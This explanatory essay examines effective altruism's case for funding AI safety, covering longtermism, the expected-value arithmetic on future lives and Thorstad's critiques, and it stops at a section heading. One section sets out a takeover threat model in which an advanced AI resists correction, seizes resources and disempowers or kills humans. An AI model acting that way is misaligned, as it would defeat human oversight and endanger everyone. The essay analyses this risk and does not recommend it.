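# AI extinction risk as a philanthropic cause: future people, global subjects and the case for funding AI safety

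## Background: effective altruism, extinction risk and advanced AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research field that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and time do the most good. Its early organisations mostly compared charities that fight poverty and disease. Many of its members now also hold that preventing human extinction from advanced artificial intelligence is among the best uses of charitable money. They hold this in large part because extinction would kill everyone alive at the time and also prevent the lives of all the people who might have come later. The argument combines moral philosophy, forecasts about a technology still under development, and a method for comparing charitable causes.

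### From the drowning child to a movement

The movement's philosophical roots lie in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, an essay the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972) wrote about a refugee crisis. Some nine million people had fled East Bengal for India and were short of food, shelter and medical care. Singer argued that if you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning in it, you ought to wade in, even though you will muddy your clothes. The case illustrates the general principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Singer also gave a weaker version, which he thought was enough for the Bengal case. It says that we must prevent very bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

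The weaker version applies whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, and whether one person or a million could help. Singer allowed that we may know better what a neighbour needs than what a stranger abroad needs, but thought that relief organisations with local staff had largely removed this excuse. So even the weaker version implies that a well-off person who buys unneeded new clothes instead of giving to famine relief does something wrong, though most people would see only a missed chance to be generous.

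Singer's principle does not tell a donor which charity to choose. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, eight friends who worked in finance tried to answer that question in their spare time. They found little public information about what charities achieved, and the private foundations they asked refused to share their findings. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and made GiveWell a full-time charity evaluator. In an AFP explainer that The Standard carried in October 2026, Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Madrid, said that earlier evaluators had looked at things like overheads and executive pay, while GiveWell and similar groups asked how much good an organisation did.

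The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 for people willing to pledge a substantial share of their income, now at least 10 per cent, to effective charities. Within a year, its 64 members had pledged $21 million. The organisation's more recent page, *We're a global community giving part of our income*, reports that 11,207 people have taken the 10 per cent pledge and that the community has donated over $500 million.

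The name "effective altruism" came last, and MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, dates it to 3 December 2011, when seventeen people chose it while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill defines effective altruism as two projects: working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and acting on the answer. As a working hypothesis, MacAskill takes "good" to mean well-being, with everyone's counting equally. Unlike Singer's essay, the definition includes no duty to give, and most of the movement leaders surveyed in 2015 did not want it to include one.

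MacAskill explains "counting equally" in the definition by comparing two worlds that contain exactly the same individuals. If the worlds differ only in who has which level of well-being, they are equally good. This condition does not apply when one world contains people whom the other lacks. A person can therefore accept it without deciding whether a world with more happy people is better, a question on which much of the extinction argument depends.

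### Three causes

In an AFP article in The Standard, Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who supports effective altruism, named the movement's three big causes: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and, "the most controversial one", global catastrophic risk. MacAskill credits the community with results from 2016 in each area. Donors paid for bednets that protected 6.5 million children from malaria, campaigners spared 360 million hens from cages, and the community helped make technical AI safety a mainstream area of machine learning research. AI safety is research and policy meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Nobody can count its benefits in the same way, because its main effect, if it succeeds, is to prevent a disaster.

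Many effective altruist (EA) organisations have shifted their focus from global poverty to AI risk in recent years, according to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025), which draws on more than 200 interviews across tropical disease, cultured meat and AI safety. But the interest in AI is older than this shift. *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'* (2023) notes that AI and related risks have topped the list of pressing problems at 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, since 2016. AFP's explainer in The Standard recounts that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was already arguing in the 2000s that AI far more capable than people might kill everyone. The online community that formed around Yudkowsky, known as rationalism, shares many members with effective altruism.

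Effective altruists also continued to fund other causes. In 2025, Giving What We Can members gave 48 per cent of their donations to global health and well-being, 14 per cent to reducing catastrophic risks, 12 per cent to animal welfare and the rest elsewhere. Most of these members are ordinary donors, and the large foundations have divided their money differently.

Effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson who could settle such priorities, as Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) points out. The movement grew steadily until 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX badly damaged it. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's public face and was later convicted of fraud. By late 2026 the movement was growing again, and the Trump administration was attacking it over its warnings about AI.

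### Extinction, existential and global catastrophic risk

Writers on this subject use three easily confused terms for very bad futures. Extinction risk is the chance that every human being dies with no human descendants. Existential risk also includes the chance of any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Global catastrophic risk is broader still, and is the chance of a disaster that endangers people worldwide, whether or not anyone survives.

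If an engineered virus killed two billion people and the survivors rebuilt over the following century, the virus would have caused a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If some people survived but civilisation never recovered, the catastrophe would be existential, although humanity would not be extinct. The virus would cause extinction only if it killed everyone.

An existential catastrophe need not involve mass death. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* gives a permanent global takeover by a totalitarian regime as one example. (Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker associated with effective altruism, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.) An estimate of existential risk therefore covers more than extinction, and readers should check which of the two risks a percentage refers to.

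Humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually become unable to support life. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that early or premature extinction is what would be catastrophic. An action that "prevents extinction" therefore postpones it, and how much it achieves depends on how long humanity would last afterwards.

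### Longtermism and its strong form

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) describes longtermism as, roughly, the view that making the long-term future go better is "a key moral priority" today. "Long-term" here can mean thousands or even millions of years. Open Philanthropy breaks the view into three premises: future people matter, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives better or worse.

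A key priority may still be one among several. A longtermist in this modest sense could divide a donation between malaria nets and pandemic prevention and see nothing inconsistent in it. Strong longtermism goes further, holding that far-future effects usually settle what is best to do. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, state it for what they regard as the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society or an individual should spend money with no restriction on the cause, or which career to choose. They take the far future to begin at some surprisingly distant point, say 100 years from now, and make two claims about these decisions:

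- Every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future.
- Every option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

In both claims, "best" means best given what a person could reasonably expect at the time of choosing. Greaves and MacAskill accept that saving a child from malaria is a large benefit, but they think other uses of the money have expected benefits many times larger. They allow that distributing bednets might be the best way to improve the far future, though they think this unlikely.

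These claims are axiological, meaning they concern which options are better. Greaves and MacAskill also defend a deontic version, about what people ought to do. Someone might accept the axiological version but reject the deontic one. They might agree that an extinction-prevention project would do more good than a clinic but deny that anyone is obliged to fund it, perhaps because of promises already made or because the people who need the clinic have a special claim.

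Concern about extinction does not require longtermism in either form, since a disaster that killed everyone would kill those alive today too. Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" for this reason. The Conversation's *What's effective altruism?* divides effective altruists a little too neatly into "neartermists", who focus on people and animals alive today, and "longtermists", and lists AI killing everyone on Earth among the longtermists' concerns.

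### Why advanced AI might be an extinction risk

The worry begins with how developers make AI systems. They train a system by adjusting it repeatedly until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it directly, and good scores are compatible with more than one underlying goal. A system might therefore behave well in every test but pursue something its makers did not intend once circumstances change. While systems are weak, their makers can notice the mistake and correct it. A system much more capable than people at planning, research and persuasion might be able to prevent the correction, and it would have a reason to, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. Even if the system hated no one, people might die because they stood in its way or because it used up what they needed to live. They might instead survive but permanently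 lose any say over what happens, which would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

Competition makes the problem worse. A developer that suspects a fault can stop to investigate only by letting less careful rivals get ahead, and governments face the same difficulty with one another. The Economist, in an October 2026 leader that the Hindustan Times carried as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, found it ironic that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood the dangers would control the technology, but probably sped it up by adding more competing laboratories. Some American critics want to go faster still, so that China does not win. Restraint is still possible. The leader reports that OpenAI dropped plans to release its latest model in September 2026 after it appeared too dangerous in testing. This is good evidence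 that ordinary commercial development can produce dangerous systems, but much weaker evidence that such a system would take control from humanity. The case for that step still rests mainly on the reasoning above.

### Whom philanthropy is for

Bednet distribution, cage-free campaigns and AI safety work differ in whom they aim to help as well as in their methods. Taillandier and colleagues call these beneficiaries "global subjects", meaning worldwide groups on whose behalf philanthropy claims to act. They identify three candidates in effective altruism: the global poor, sentient beings (all creatures able to feel, human or not) and future people. They argue that effective altruists, in choosing among these groups, also define which problems count as global, meaning that they concern the whole world and deserve priority across borders.

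The groups overlap, since a poor farmer is a sentient being and the farmer's great-grandchildren will be future people. But each rests on a different extension of moral concern. In his pond argument, Singer holds that physical distance doesn't excuse us from helping. Extending this concern to hens also requires setting aside differences of species, and extending it to people born in the year 3000 requires setting aside distance in time. Concern about extinction requires a further step, because the future people it affects would never exist, rather than live badly. Someone can accept the pond argument without accepting all of this, and Singer himself, as Taillandier and colleagues note, expressed reservations in 2015 about ranking existential risk above the fight against poverty.

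### The extinction argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument for funding AI safety on behalf of future people can be put informally as follows.

1. Future people matter. A life counts for no less because it takes place centuries from now.
2. There could be very many of them, far more than the number of people alive today.
3. Advanced AI could prevent their existence by causing human extinction.
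4. Money can lower the chance of this, by paying for research and policy that make AI safer.

If all four steps hold, a donation that reduces the risk even slightly could have an enormous expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability). Critics dispute each step.

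## The calculation that links future lives to AI safety grants

A donor who wants to compare AI safety with bednets has to put numbers on these four steps. The calculation is then simple arithmetic, and its result depends mostly on how many people will live in the future if humanity survives and how much a given sum of money raises the chance of survival.

- Expected lives saved = number of future lives × reduction in the probability of extinction
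- Cost per expected life = cost ÷ expected lives saved

Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity avoids extinction this century, and a $10 million research programme lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. The programme then saves a million lives in expectation, at $10 each. The million is an average over possible outcomes. The programme will almost certainly save nobody, because humanity would have survived without it or will die out despite it, but it has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and saving all trillion lives.

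The formula counts people who are never born as losses, which presupposes the total view or something close to it. It also gives a life ten thousand years from now the same weight as a life today. Greaves and MacAskill admit that their argument fails if we discount well-being even modestly just because it is in the future, though nearly all moral philosophers reject such a discount.

### From astronomical waste to maxipok

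In *Astronomical Waste*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) first calculated the loss of future lives from delays in settling space, rather than from extinction. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly ten trillion (10^13) stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every century of delay in settling them would mean 10^23 fewer lives, or more than ten trillion for each second of delay. Counting simulated minds would raise the figure to about 10^29 a second.

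Bostrom thought this argument supported caution, although it seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction would waste all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he reckoned that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He concluded that utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should make reducing the risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

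Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), started from somewhat broader assumptions. Greaves and MacAskill summarise its view as being that the most important thing is to do what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory. A donor who accepts this will care about extinction and about whether the civilisation that survives is a good one.

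In the same year, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gave a version of the calculation that counts only people on Earth. Suppose that a billion people live on Earth at any one time, and that this continues for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8, or 100 million, expected lives. If the reduction cost $1 billion, each expected life would cost $10.

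Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes. Under this rule, someone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. People can apply the rule without doing the arithmetic, but anyone who follows it strictly ignores the difference between a tolerable future and a wonderful one, even though that difference could be worth an enormous number of lives.

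In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the chance of one from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at one in ten thousand. On these estimates, almost all the risk comes from things people do, including building AI.

### How many future lives?

Greaves and MacAskill give the most careful published version of the calculation. They estimate the number of future lives by multiplying how long civilisation might last by how many people could live at once. A typical mammalian species lasts between half a million and six million years. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives in each century, 10^14 people are still to come. The number rises to 10^27 if people settle the solar system and 10^36 if they settle the Milky Way, and it would be larger still if digital minds counted.

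These scenarios matter even if they are unlikely. A 0.01 per cent chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10^32 to the expected number of future people, so beliefs about the smaller scenarios make almost no difference to the total. Even a 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. Greaves and MacAskill adopt 10^24 as their main estimate, with a low estimate of 10^18 and a "restricted" estimate of 10^14 for readers who rule out space settlement and digital minds. The low estimate requires only a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity settles the solar system.

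An expected number calculated this way depends mostly on the largest future its author has not ruled out. The restricted estimate is therefore the more informative test, because it shows whether the argument holds without such futures.

### The figures for AI safety

Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on how far spending would reduce the risk from AI. Expert judgement tended to put the probability of existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at between 1 and 10 per cent. Greaves and MacAskill assume a much lower figure, a 0.1 per cent chance over the coming century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1 per cent of this risk, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000.

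On the main estimate of future lives, every $100 spent on AI safety then does as much good as saving a trillion lives. The figure is a million lives on the low estimate and 100 on the restricted estimate. Bednets save a life for around $4,000, or about 0.025 lives per $100.

AI matters more to the argument than its place as one of several examples suggests. Greaves and MacAskill make the same calculation for other dangers. On the restricted estimate, which excludes space settlement and digital minds, $100 saves 0.00003 lives if spent on finding the remaining large asteroids and 0.02 if spent on pandemic defences. Bednets save more than either. AI safety is the only one of these ways to spend more money now that beats bednets, and it does so by a factor of 4,000. It also has the weakest evidence. The asteroid and pandemic figures start from published estimates of what a programme costs and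 achieves, whereas the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1 per cent of AI catastrophes is the two philosophers' own judgement.

The critical essay *against longtermism* quotes an earlier version of the paper, which used 10^15 future lives and the same 0.001 per cent reduction for $1 billion. The main estimate of future lives in the 2021 version is a billion times larger. An input that can change that much between drafts does not function as a measurement, though a supporter could fairly call the conclusion robust because it did not change.

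The figures also apply only to the next dollars spent. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, spent under $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill were unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney find that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism and leave open whether a more expansive one is right.

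### What survival is worth if the danger continues

The effects of most attempts to improve the distant future probably fade as other events swamp them. Greaves and MacAskill call this "washing out" and think extinction is an exception, because extinction and survival are both what they call persistent states. Humanity will almost certainly not evolve again if it dies out, and they expect it to last a very long time if it survives. The first claim is hard to dispute, but David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the second.

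Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, begins with a simple model taken from Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth a fixed amount, v. Each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, of surviving two (1 − r)^2, and so on, so the expected value of the whole future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only 4v, or four centuries of human life, if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but 999v if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

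Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity does survive, it gains this century's v and still has the same uncertain future ahead, worth v(1 − r)/r. These add up to v/r. The project is therefore worth

fr × v/r = fv

The risk level cancels out. If r is 20 per cent and f is 10 per cent, the project lowers this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent. Survival is worth 5v, so this reduction of 2 percentage points is worth 2 per cent of 5v, or 0.1v. A 10 per cent cut in a much lower risk would also be worth 0.1v, because when the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more of it but the future that the project protects is shorter.

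If the project removes a fixed number of percentage points instead, it is worth less when the risk is high. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2 per cent than when it is 20 per cent. This is a problem for people who argue for AI safety by stressing how much danger humanity faces from all sources.

The value 0.1v is still large. If ten billion people live in a century, it amounts to a billion lives. The model removes only the further multiplication by thousands or trillions of later centuries.

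Thorstad tries several ways to restore the high value of reducing risk. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, the value of the 10 per cent cut rises from 0.1v to 0.5v. The cut is worth 4.5v if value grows with the square of the century's number, and 60.5v if it grows with the cube, as it might during steady expansion through space. Without growth, even a project that cut the risk by 10 per cent in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of v. Thorstad concludes that a person who thinks present risk is high needs a different assumption.

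### The time of perils

The assumption is that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

If this century's risk stays at 20 per cent but the risk in every later century is 0.1 per cent, humanity gains v now and a future worth v × 0.999/0.001 = 999v by surviving this century, for a total of 1,000v. The project still adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, so it is worth 2 per cent of 1,000v, or 20v. The lower risk forecast for later centuries makes the project 200 times more valuable.

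The dangerous period has to be short. The project is worth 16v if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten, and only 0.4v if it lasts twenty. At fifty centuries the value is back to 0.1v, because humanity has only about a one in 70,000 chance of reaching the safer time that follows. The later risk also has to be very low. With two dangerous centuries and a risk of 1 per cent a century afterwards, the project is worth 1.6v.

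Sagan and Ord hope that the danger will end as humanity's wisdom catches up with its power. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or how far it would lower the risk. If all countries came to act as one, a country with 5 per cent of the world's population would be protecting twenty times as many people as before, while India and China, with over 15 per cent each, would be protecting fewer than seven times as many. The governments of large countries might then take extinction up to twenty times more seriously, but the argument needs the risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or more.

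Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) instead made an economic argument, using a growth model in which people work either on goods to consume or on safety. Risk rises with consumption and falls with safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose. A society that allocates its work optimally therefore devotes a growing share of it to safety. Under some conditions, the risk falls towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

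Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but points out that advances in technology, rather than consumption, drive the risks from AI and engineered viruses, so the results Aschenbrenner proved for consumption may not apply to them. Societies also don't allocate their work optimally. Every country benefits when another pays for global safety, so each has a reason to pay too little.

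Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord estimates that these are a tiny part of the danger, and a few colonists on Mars would not stop an AI that had already taken control of Earth. More generally, pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Technology will become more powerful still, which is a reason to doubt that the risk will fall.

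### Could aligned AI end the danger?

Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most for AI safety grants, saying it is too large for the paper. The argument is that AI that shared humanity's goals might itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. If so, humanity would have to get through the arrival of superintelligence only once, unlike most dangers, and success would also protect it against engineered viruses and nuclear war. The value of work on AI safety would then be much closer to 20v than the value of work on any other risk.

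Greaves and MacAskill describe part of the mechanism that could make safety last, though they use it to explain a danger. Software can copy itself and does not age, so a superintelligent system that controlled civilisation could stay in control as long as civilisation lasted. A dictator could use such a system to make a regime permanent. If AI did not take control in this way, it would be one more powerful technology in the hands of competing states, and it might help them invent new weapons as quickly as new defences. The hope of lasting safety is coherent, but it depends on a particular kind of AI transition, and nobody has evidence from past technologies of how likely that is.

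But a defender of the calculation does not have to believe in the time of perils. Suppose you give it a 1 per cent chance, but think that if the danger ends, the risk will fall to one in a million per century. Surviving this century would then be worth a million v, and the project 20,000v. A 1 per cent chance of that is still worth 200v. Thorstad's criticisms make the hypothesis look unsupported, but an unsupported hypothesis may still deserve a 1 per cent credence. So the model does not refute the argument, but it does show that someone who expects high risk to continue can reach an astronomical result only by relying on a future they think improbable.

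### Errors in the moral mathematics

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies the same reasoning to published estimates. The first mistake it alleges is confusing the risk in one period with the total risk over all periods. For all the people in Bostrom's example to live, humanity must survive ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of that, it must keep the risk in each century below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20 per cent that many longtermists accept for this century. Reducing *total* risk by a millionth of a percentage point may therefore require an enormous change in every century, and people alive today control only the first few.

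Bostrom's example assumes a population that amounts to a billion lives a century. In the simple model, with a constant extinction risk of 20 per cent a century, surviving this century is worth five billion lives. Lowering this century's risk by 10^-8 therefore saves 50 lives in expectation, compared with 100 million by Bostrom's multiplication. That multiplication is correct only if humanity is safe for a billion years once it avoids extinction now, which is the most extreme form of the time of perils hypothesis.

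The second mistake is to ignore background risk. Preventing one catastrophe leaves humanity exposed to all the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) calculated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1 per cent, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In one of their models, saving a year of life cost $18 to $50. When Thorstad added a total risk of 20 per cent a century from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowered the risk only in the present century, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. The same problem applies to AI safety grants unless making AI safe also reduces the other risks.

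The third mistake is to assume that humanity will fill whatever space it has. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from over 5 in 1965, and fertility in most rich countries has been below replacement level for decades. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world average settles at 1.66, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, even with no extinction risk. Some argue that groups with many children will eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly in these groups too, and that children only partly inherit their parents' preference for large families. This answer is reasonable for the next two or three centuries, but projecting a trend a few generations old over thousands of years is nearly as speculative as predicting the settlement of the galaxy. The projection also doesn't cover digital populations, which Thorstad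 agrees might grow much more easily.

"Mistake" is perhaps too strong a word, since each of these is an assumption that somebody could defend. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, rejects Thorstad's conclusion and offers 10^52 as an example of how many people the future could hold. But numbers of that size are relevant only if the risk eventually falls close to zero, so the dispute again depends on whether we live in a time of perils.

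The table below shows how the result changes with the number of lives that depend on surviving this century. Every row uses the same figure for AI safety, Greaves and MacAskill's reduction in risk of one in 100,000 for $1 billion.

| Assumption about the future | Lives at stake | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 10^24 | A ten-billionth of a dollar |
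| Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate | 10^14 | $1 |
| Ten billion lives a century; risk of 0.1% in each later century | 10^13 | $10 |
| Ten billion lives a century; constant risk of 1% | 10^12 | $100 |
| Ten billion lives a century; constant risk of 20% | 5 × 10^10 | $2,000 |
| Fertility settles at 1.66; no later extinction risk | 2 to 3 × 10^10 | $3,300 to $5,000 |

At the bottom of the table, AI safety costs about as much per life as bednets, but this does not show that the two are equally good. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent, and $1 billion still prevents one in a hundred such catastrophes, every cost in the table falls a hundredfold, and AI safety costs far less per life than bednets even in a permanently dangerous world. If the chance stays at 0.1 per cent but $1 billion prevents only one in ten thousand, every cost rises a hundredfold.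 Neither change would affect the choice between the two causes if 10^24 lives were at stake, but with fifty billion at stake, the choice depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much grants can reduce the risk, which are the numbers with the poorest evidence. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may still be quite valuable.

### Should tiny probabilities dominate?

Many people accept the arithmetic but refuse to act on it. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times more than the safe option, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it prefers such gambles however small the probability, provided the prize is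 large enough.

The main reply is that the alternatives are worse. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas move from the safe option to the gamble in small steps. The safe option saves a thousand lives for certain. A 99.9 per cent chance of saving a vastly larger number seems better. Each later step reduces the probability by another thousandth of itself and again enormously increases the number saved. After about 28,000 steps, the probability is one in a trillion. If every step is an improvement, and if "better than" carries over from one step to the next, the last gamble is better than saving the thousand lives for certain.

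To avoid this result, we have to say that at some step no prize, however large, could make up for a tiny loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this "timidity". They show that it leads to extreme caution in some cases and makes the ranking of our options depend on distant facts that our choice cannot affect. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues similarly that someone who rejects fanaticism might need to know what happened in ancient Egypt before deciding which charity to support today.

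These arguments show that every theory of choice under uncertainty gives uncomfortable answers in some cases. They do not show that fanaticism is true, and a person may reasonably be more confident that saving the thousand lives is right than in any of the principles that count against it. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

They also reply that the probabilities are not very small. People wear seat belts and cycle helmets to reduce risks of one in a million, and on their figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. This reply works better for governments and large foundations than for individuals, because at the same rate a $10,000 donation would have a one in ten billion chance.

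The reply covers only the probability that the money makes a difference. The main estimate of 10^24 lives also depends on small probabilities that humanity fills the solar system or the galaxy. Any calculation that gives the time of perils a 1 per cent chance, and lets that chance decide the result, relies on a small probability too. A donor who won't base the choice on remote possibilities can still use the lower rows of the table, where any advantage for AI safety is of ordinary size.

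### Can anyone foresee the effects?

Hilary Greaves's paper *Cluelessness* (2016) deals with a different doubt, about the effects of our actions that we can't foresee. Even a trip to the shops slightly changes who meets whom and when, and so which people are born centuries later. These effects will probably outweigh anything the shopper intended. Greaves argued that they should not trouble us in everyday decisions, because we have no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones, so the two cancel in expectation.

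An action's possible good and bad effects don't cancel neatly when we have particular reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Ord, for example, thinks that research on deflecting asteroids would be a bad idea, because the same technology could steer one towards Earth. AI is already another example if The Economist is right that effective altruists sped up the technology by helping to found laboratories that were supposed to make it safe.

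Greaves and MacAskill answer that it would be overly pessimistic to think AI safety work no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems right, but the calculation also depends on how much more likely success is. If a grant has a 60 per cent chance of helping and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if it were sure to help. If the odds are 51 to 49, it is a fiftieth. A fiftyfold reduction matters little if 10^24 lives are at stake, but it would raise an estimated cost of $2,000 per life saved to $100,000, far more than bednets cost per life saved.

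There may also be considerations that nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who could not have known to aim for an earlier scientific revolution and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. They reply that we can include a category for "everything else" in the calculation and still act sensibly on what we know. Thorstad is less reassured, because if earlier calculations left out three factors that can each change the answer manyfold, later ones have probably left out others.

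A sceptic can make the same point with numbers. Greaves and MacAskill consider a case with 10^14 future lives, a 0.001 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, and a 0.001 per cent cut in that chance for $1 billion. Each $100 spent on AI safety would then save 0.001 lives, against 0.025 for bednets. They think no reasonable person would hold all these views together, but admit that others disagree. Few people now would put the risk from AI so low. But the effect of $1 billion on that risk could be far above or below their estimate, and neither they nor their critics have a way to measure it.

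Christian Tarsney modelled the worry about foresight in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). The further ahead we look, the more time there is for a later event to wipe out the difference we made. Tarsney compared two ways to spend $1 million. One provides 10,000 years of healthy life for certain, about what good global health programmes achieve. The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, after which it spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. As Thorstad reports the results, the second is better in expectation if the yearly chance of a later extinction is below 0.0135 per cent, or about 1.3 per cent a century.

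Thorstad then changed one assumption, allowing a thousand years for each move to the next star because settlers would probably stay on a new planet until it became crowded. The long-term option was then better only if the risk was below about 0.15 per cent a century. At Tarsney's original threshold, the short-term option was 500 times better.

Even the slower version assumes that humanity keeps spreading from star to star, so much of the long-term option's value still comes from a future that may be very unlikely. Tarsney therefore concluded that the case for longtermism looks strong to someone willing to act on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but that for anyone else it depends on plausible though far from obvious claims about how the future will go.

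## Whether people who may never exist have a moral claim

The calculation counts every life that extinction would prevent as a loss. The first step of the argument, that future people matter, does not establish that preventing a life is a loss. Suppose a company buries toxic waste that will leak in 500 years and poison a village. Few people would excuse the company because the villagers are not alive yet. But the villagers in this example will exist and be harmed, whereas the people whose lives extinction prevents will never exist. Someone can care equally about everyone who will ever live and still deny that it is bad for fewer people to live.

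The argument therefore depends on the further claim that a world is worse if it lacks happy people it could have contained. Philosophers call the study of such claims population ethics, and every position in it has at least one consequence most people find hard to accept.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The debate usually starts from a comparison in *Reasons and Persons* by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1984). Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that peace is the best of these outcomes and the war that kills everyone is the worst. Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

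With eight billion people alive, a war that kills 99 per cent of them kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills only 80 million more. Anyone who compares the wars by number of deaths will agree with the majority. Parfit, however, judged them by what could happen afterwards. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so if the survivors of the 99 per cent war rebuild, almost all of human history is still to come.

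Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the happiness lost to extinction. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, would regret that the highest achievements in these areas never came. Parfit had special hopes for secular ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

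Only the utilitarian reason for preventing extinction produces the enormous numbers in the calculation. If the future would hold 10^24 people instead of 10^16, a utilitarian has to count extinction as a hundred million times worse. Someone who regrets the symphonies that would go unwritten does not have to, because a hundred million times as many people would not write symphonies a hundred million times as good.

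### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

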